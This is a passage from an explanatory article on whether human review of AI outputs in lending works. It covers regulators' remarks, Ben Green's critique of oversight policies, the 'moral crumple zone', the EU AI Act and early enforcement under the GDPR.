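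Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned that having people check individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They considered overall accountability more important and wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before they used AI. Another version of the article names an executive of IOSCO, the global body of securities regulators, instead of the FSB.

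Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank conference in Portugal on 29 June that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything an AI agent does, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. She said that better frameworks for governance and accountability might be necessary. She opened the speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), by saying that the length of the software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024, and she thought the pace might have picked up again since.

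Firms had made the same point to the Bank of England in late 2025. At three roundtables, participants from banks and insurers said that AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes (Bank of England, 2026). These were the firms' views rather than the Bank's. Firms would save money if they needed fewer reviewers, though that doesn't make their views wrong.

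Agents are harder to oversee than credit scores. Suppose the lender's agent answers 5,000 client messages a month and takes 20 steps for each, such as opening the file, looking up a rule and changing a payment date. A person who spent 30 seconds approving each step would need 833 hours a month and would see each step without its context. Reviewing all 3,000 proposed loan refusals for 12 minutes each would take 600 hours, which is expensive but possible. For the agent, it makes more sense to limit what it can do, monitor the results and require approval only for steps that matter, such as refusing a request for a payment break.

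The best argument for holding the firm responsible is that it controls most of the causes of automation bias, from workloads to bonuses. If management is accountable for wrong refusals, it has a reason to check whether its reviewers catch them, and to replace the review with something better if they don't.

However, this only works if someone can see the results, and a lender's accounts don't show wrongful refusals. A supervisor therefore has to ask for the seeded-error tests and repeat reviews described earlier, which none of the guidance from the three financial authorities requires. Ms Novak also still needs her individual rights, because a good average doesn't help her if her own refusal was wrong.

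| Source | Position on over-reliance | Does it bind firms? |
|---|---|---|
| ESMA's 2024 statement | A risk for both firms and clients | No, but the investment rules behind it do |
| EIOPA's 2025 opinion | No mention; staff need enough training for effective oversight | No; it guides national supervisors |
| EBA's 2025 comparison | No added duty | No |
| EDPS's 2025 paper and 2026 checklist | Detailed advice on training, working conditions and measurement | No; the EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions |
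| Data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines | A token review does not count as human involvement | No, but Article 22 of the GDPR does |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias | Yes, for credit scores from December 2027 |
| Bank of England and FSB remarks, 2026 | Checking individual outputs is not enough | No |

### Green's case against oversight rules

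The American scholar Ben Green has made the most developed argument for moving responsibility from the reviewer to the institution. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. These policies rely on people to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, but people can't do this reliably, according to the evidence he reviewed. He also found that relying on such oversight makes flawed algorithms look safe enough to use.

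The second flaw would be serious even if reviewers did some good. Green argues that oversight policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026, *Humanwashing*). Suppose a newspaper reports that a lender's score is wrong for one applicant in ten. Without reviewers, the lender would have to defend the score or withdraw it, but if it has reviewers, it can reply that an employee makes every final decision, which shifts attention from the score to the employee.

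The title of Wilson and colleagues' paper plays on "greenwashing", the practice of making a product look more environmentally friendly than it is. They object to the phrase "human in the loop" itself. It fits a remotely controlled robot, which sends sensor information to an operator and receives her instructions. Most decision systems have no comparable exchange, so the phrase doesn't describe what the person sees or can change. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it.

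The law can reward firms for being vague about what their human reviewers do. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a person played a role. Wilson and colleagues cite the criticism that this gave firms a reason to mention a person without explaining what she did. Article 22 of the GDPR creates a similar incentive, because a lender doesn't need an exception for automated decisions if its reviewers count as making the decision. The requirement that review be meaningful limits this incentive, but only where an authority or court checks whether the firm has met it.

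Green would require a public body to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review this justification through a democratic process, and the body could start using the algorithm only after approval.

A lender could meet the demand for evidence by running a trial with seeded errors before launching a new score. If its reviewers added more errors than they removed, it could not present them as a safeguard and would have to change the review or do without the score. The democratic requirement is harder to apply to lenders, because Green was writing about governments and nobody expects a public vote on a private bank's software. But banking law offers a model, since banks already need their supervisor's permission to use their own rating models to calculate capital requirements.

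Green's claim about what human reviewers can do is too sweeping if it is meant to cover every workplace. The Polish job centres fit his description, but the hotline staff in Allegheny County and the clinicians with the knee scans did notice errors. His proposal still works if some reviewers are good, because it requires each organisation to find out whether its own reviewers notice errors. A lender whose reviewers do should have no trouble showing it.

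### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person, such as a reviewer, who takes the blame when a system fails even though they had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

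In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. As the EDPS recounts, investigators found that her distraction had kept her from reacting in time, but also that Uber hadn't done enough to make sure its drivers were paying attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

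The operator was at fault, but her employer had assigned her to watch a machine that nearly always works and step in within seconds when it doesn't, a job people are known to do badly. A lender's reviewer has a less dramatic version of that job. If a nurse whose credit file contains someone else's debts complains to a newspaper, the lender may announce, perhaps accurately, that an employee failed to follow procedure, without mentioning that the employee had three minutes for the file.

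The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says that supervising staff should not become scapegoats, and that an organisation should investigate why its procedures and tools allowed an error as well as why the person didn't stop it. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that between 2016 and 2019 sent people automated demands to repay welfare benefits. Employees were supposed to review the demands but often passed them on unchecked because management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and disciplining the employees would not have changed those targets.

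### Why keep the reviewer at all?

Defenders of human review can reply that removing the reviewer doesn't make anyone else accountable. A lender that says "the whole organisation is responsible" may have nobody who can explain a particular refusal. A named employee who read the file can answer questions from the client, an ombudsman or a court. Elish's argument is compatible with this, since she objects to blaming people for things they couldn't control. The reviewer can be held responsible for how she read the file, while her managers are held responsible for how many files they gave her.

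Another reply appeals to dignity. Some people believe it is wrong to let a machine alone decide something important about a person, however accurate the machine is. On this view, an applicant should be able to tell someone about the divorce behind her missed payments and have them consider it. Green's evidence on error rates can't refute this, because the objection isn't about errors. But a signature from someone who hasn't opened the file does nothing for the applicant's dignity, and may mislead her into thinking somebody listened. Dignity is therefore a better argument for a client's right to be heard when she challenges a decision than for a quick check she never learns about.

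A more practical reason is that a scoring model is trained on data about past applicants and may do badly with someone unlike any of them. The EDPS mentions welfare claims in which official records conflict with the income a person declares, or in which the hardship is real but undocumented. It warns against assuming that the system will recognise such cases and hand them to a person, since systems are often poor at detecting cases they can't handle.

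The same paper quotes an objection from the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. She concluded that the operator "has been given an impossible task". Her objection is persuasive if a loan officer has to predict repayment better than the model, but much less so if the officer has to notice that a payslip belongs to someone else.

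Finally, the AI Act requires safeguards besides human review. The provider of a credit-scoring system must manage its risks, test it before selling it, and ensure an appropriate level of accuracy. The training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Human oversight is meant to address the risks that remain. Green's criticism is therefore less damaging to the AI Act than to a policy that allows any algorithm as long as an employee makes the final decision. The EDPS similarly says in its checklist that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the organisation should fix the underlying problem before putting it into use.

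This reply has limits too, because the provider of a credit score normally assesses its own compliance without an outside body, and the Act doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how many wrong scores reviewers catch. A lender could therefore buy a carefully tested score and add an untested review, which is the part that worries Green most.

### Penalties so far

The AI Act's oversight duties on credit scores don't apply until December 2027, so no authority can yet fine a lender or its supplier for breaching them. Authorities have imposed several GDPR fines over automated decisions, but none of those described here was specifically for automation bias. The Hamburg and Berlin fines over rejected credit card applications were mainly for poor explanations to customers. In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because it had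 no proper procedures for riders to get human intervention in automated decisions about them.

The Amsterdam appeal court came closer when it found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers' accounts. But this was a ruling in a case brought by drivers, not a regulator's penalty, and the court didn't have to decide whether the staff had trusted the software too much.

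A future GDPR fine may not mention automation bias either, because the regulation doesn't prohibit it. An authority would more likely penalise an unlawful automated decision and use the reviewers' habit of agreeing with the machine as evidence.

National financial supervisors will generally enforce the AI Act's rules on banks' and insurers' high-risk systems. According to Colliander's *FI rustas för att granska bankernas AI* (2026), Sweden's Finansinspektionen has supported a proposal to give it this role, and the government has proposed more money for it. Colliander also sees supervisors focusing less on whether a model works and more on whether the bank can show that it controls the whole decision process and can reconstruct it afterwards.

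BaFin already has its new powers and will start supervising high-risk systems in December 2027. PYMNTS reports that BaFin plans to examine a sample of AI uses rather than every system at every bank. A supervisor with limited time will probably start with breaches that are easy to prove, such as a missing override function or untrained reviewers. It would need figures on how many wrong scores reviewers miss before it could penalise a lender whose reviewers are trained and able to override the system.
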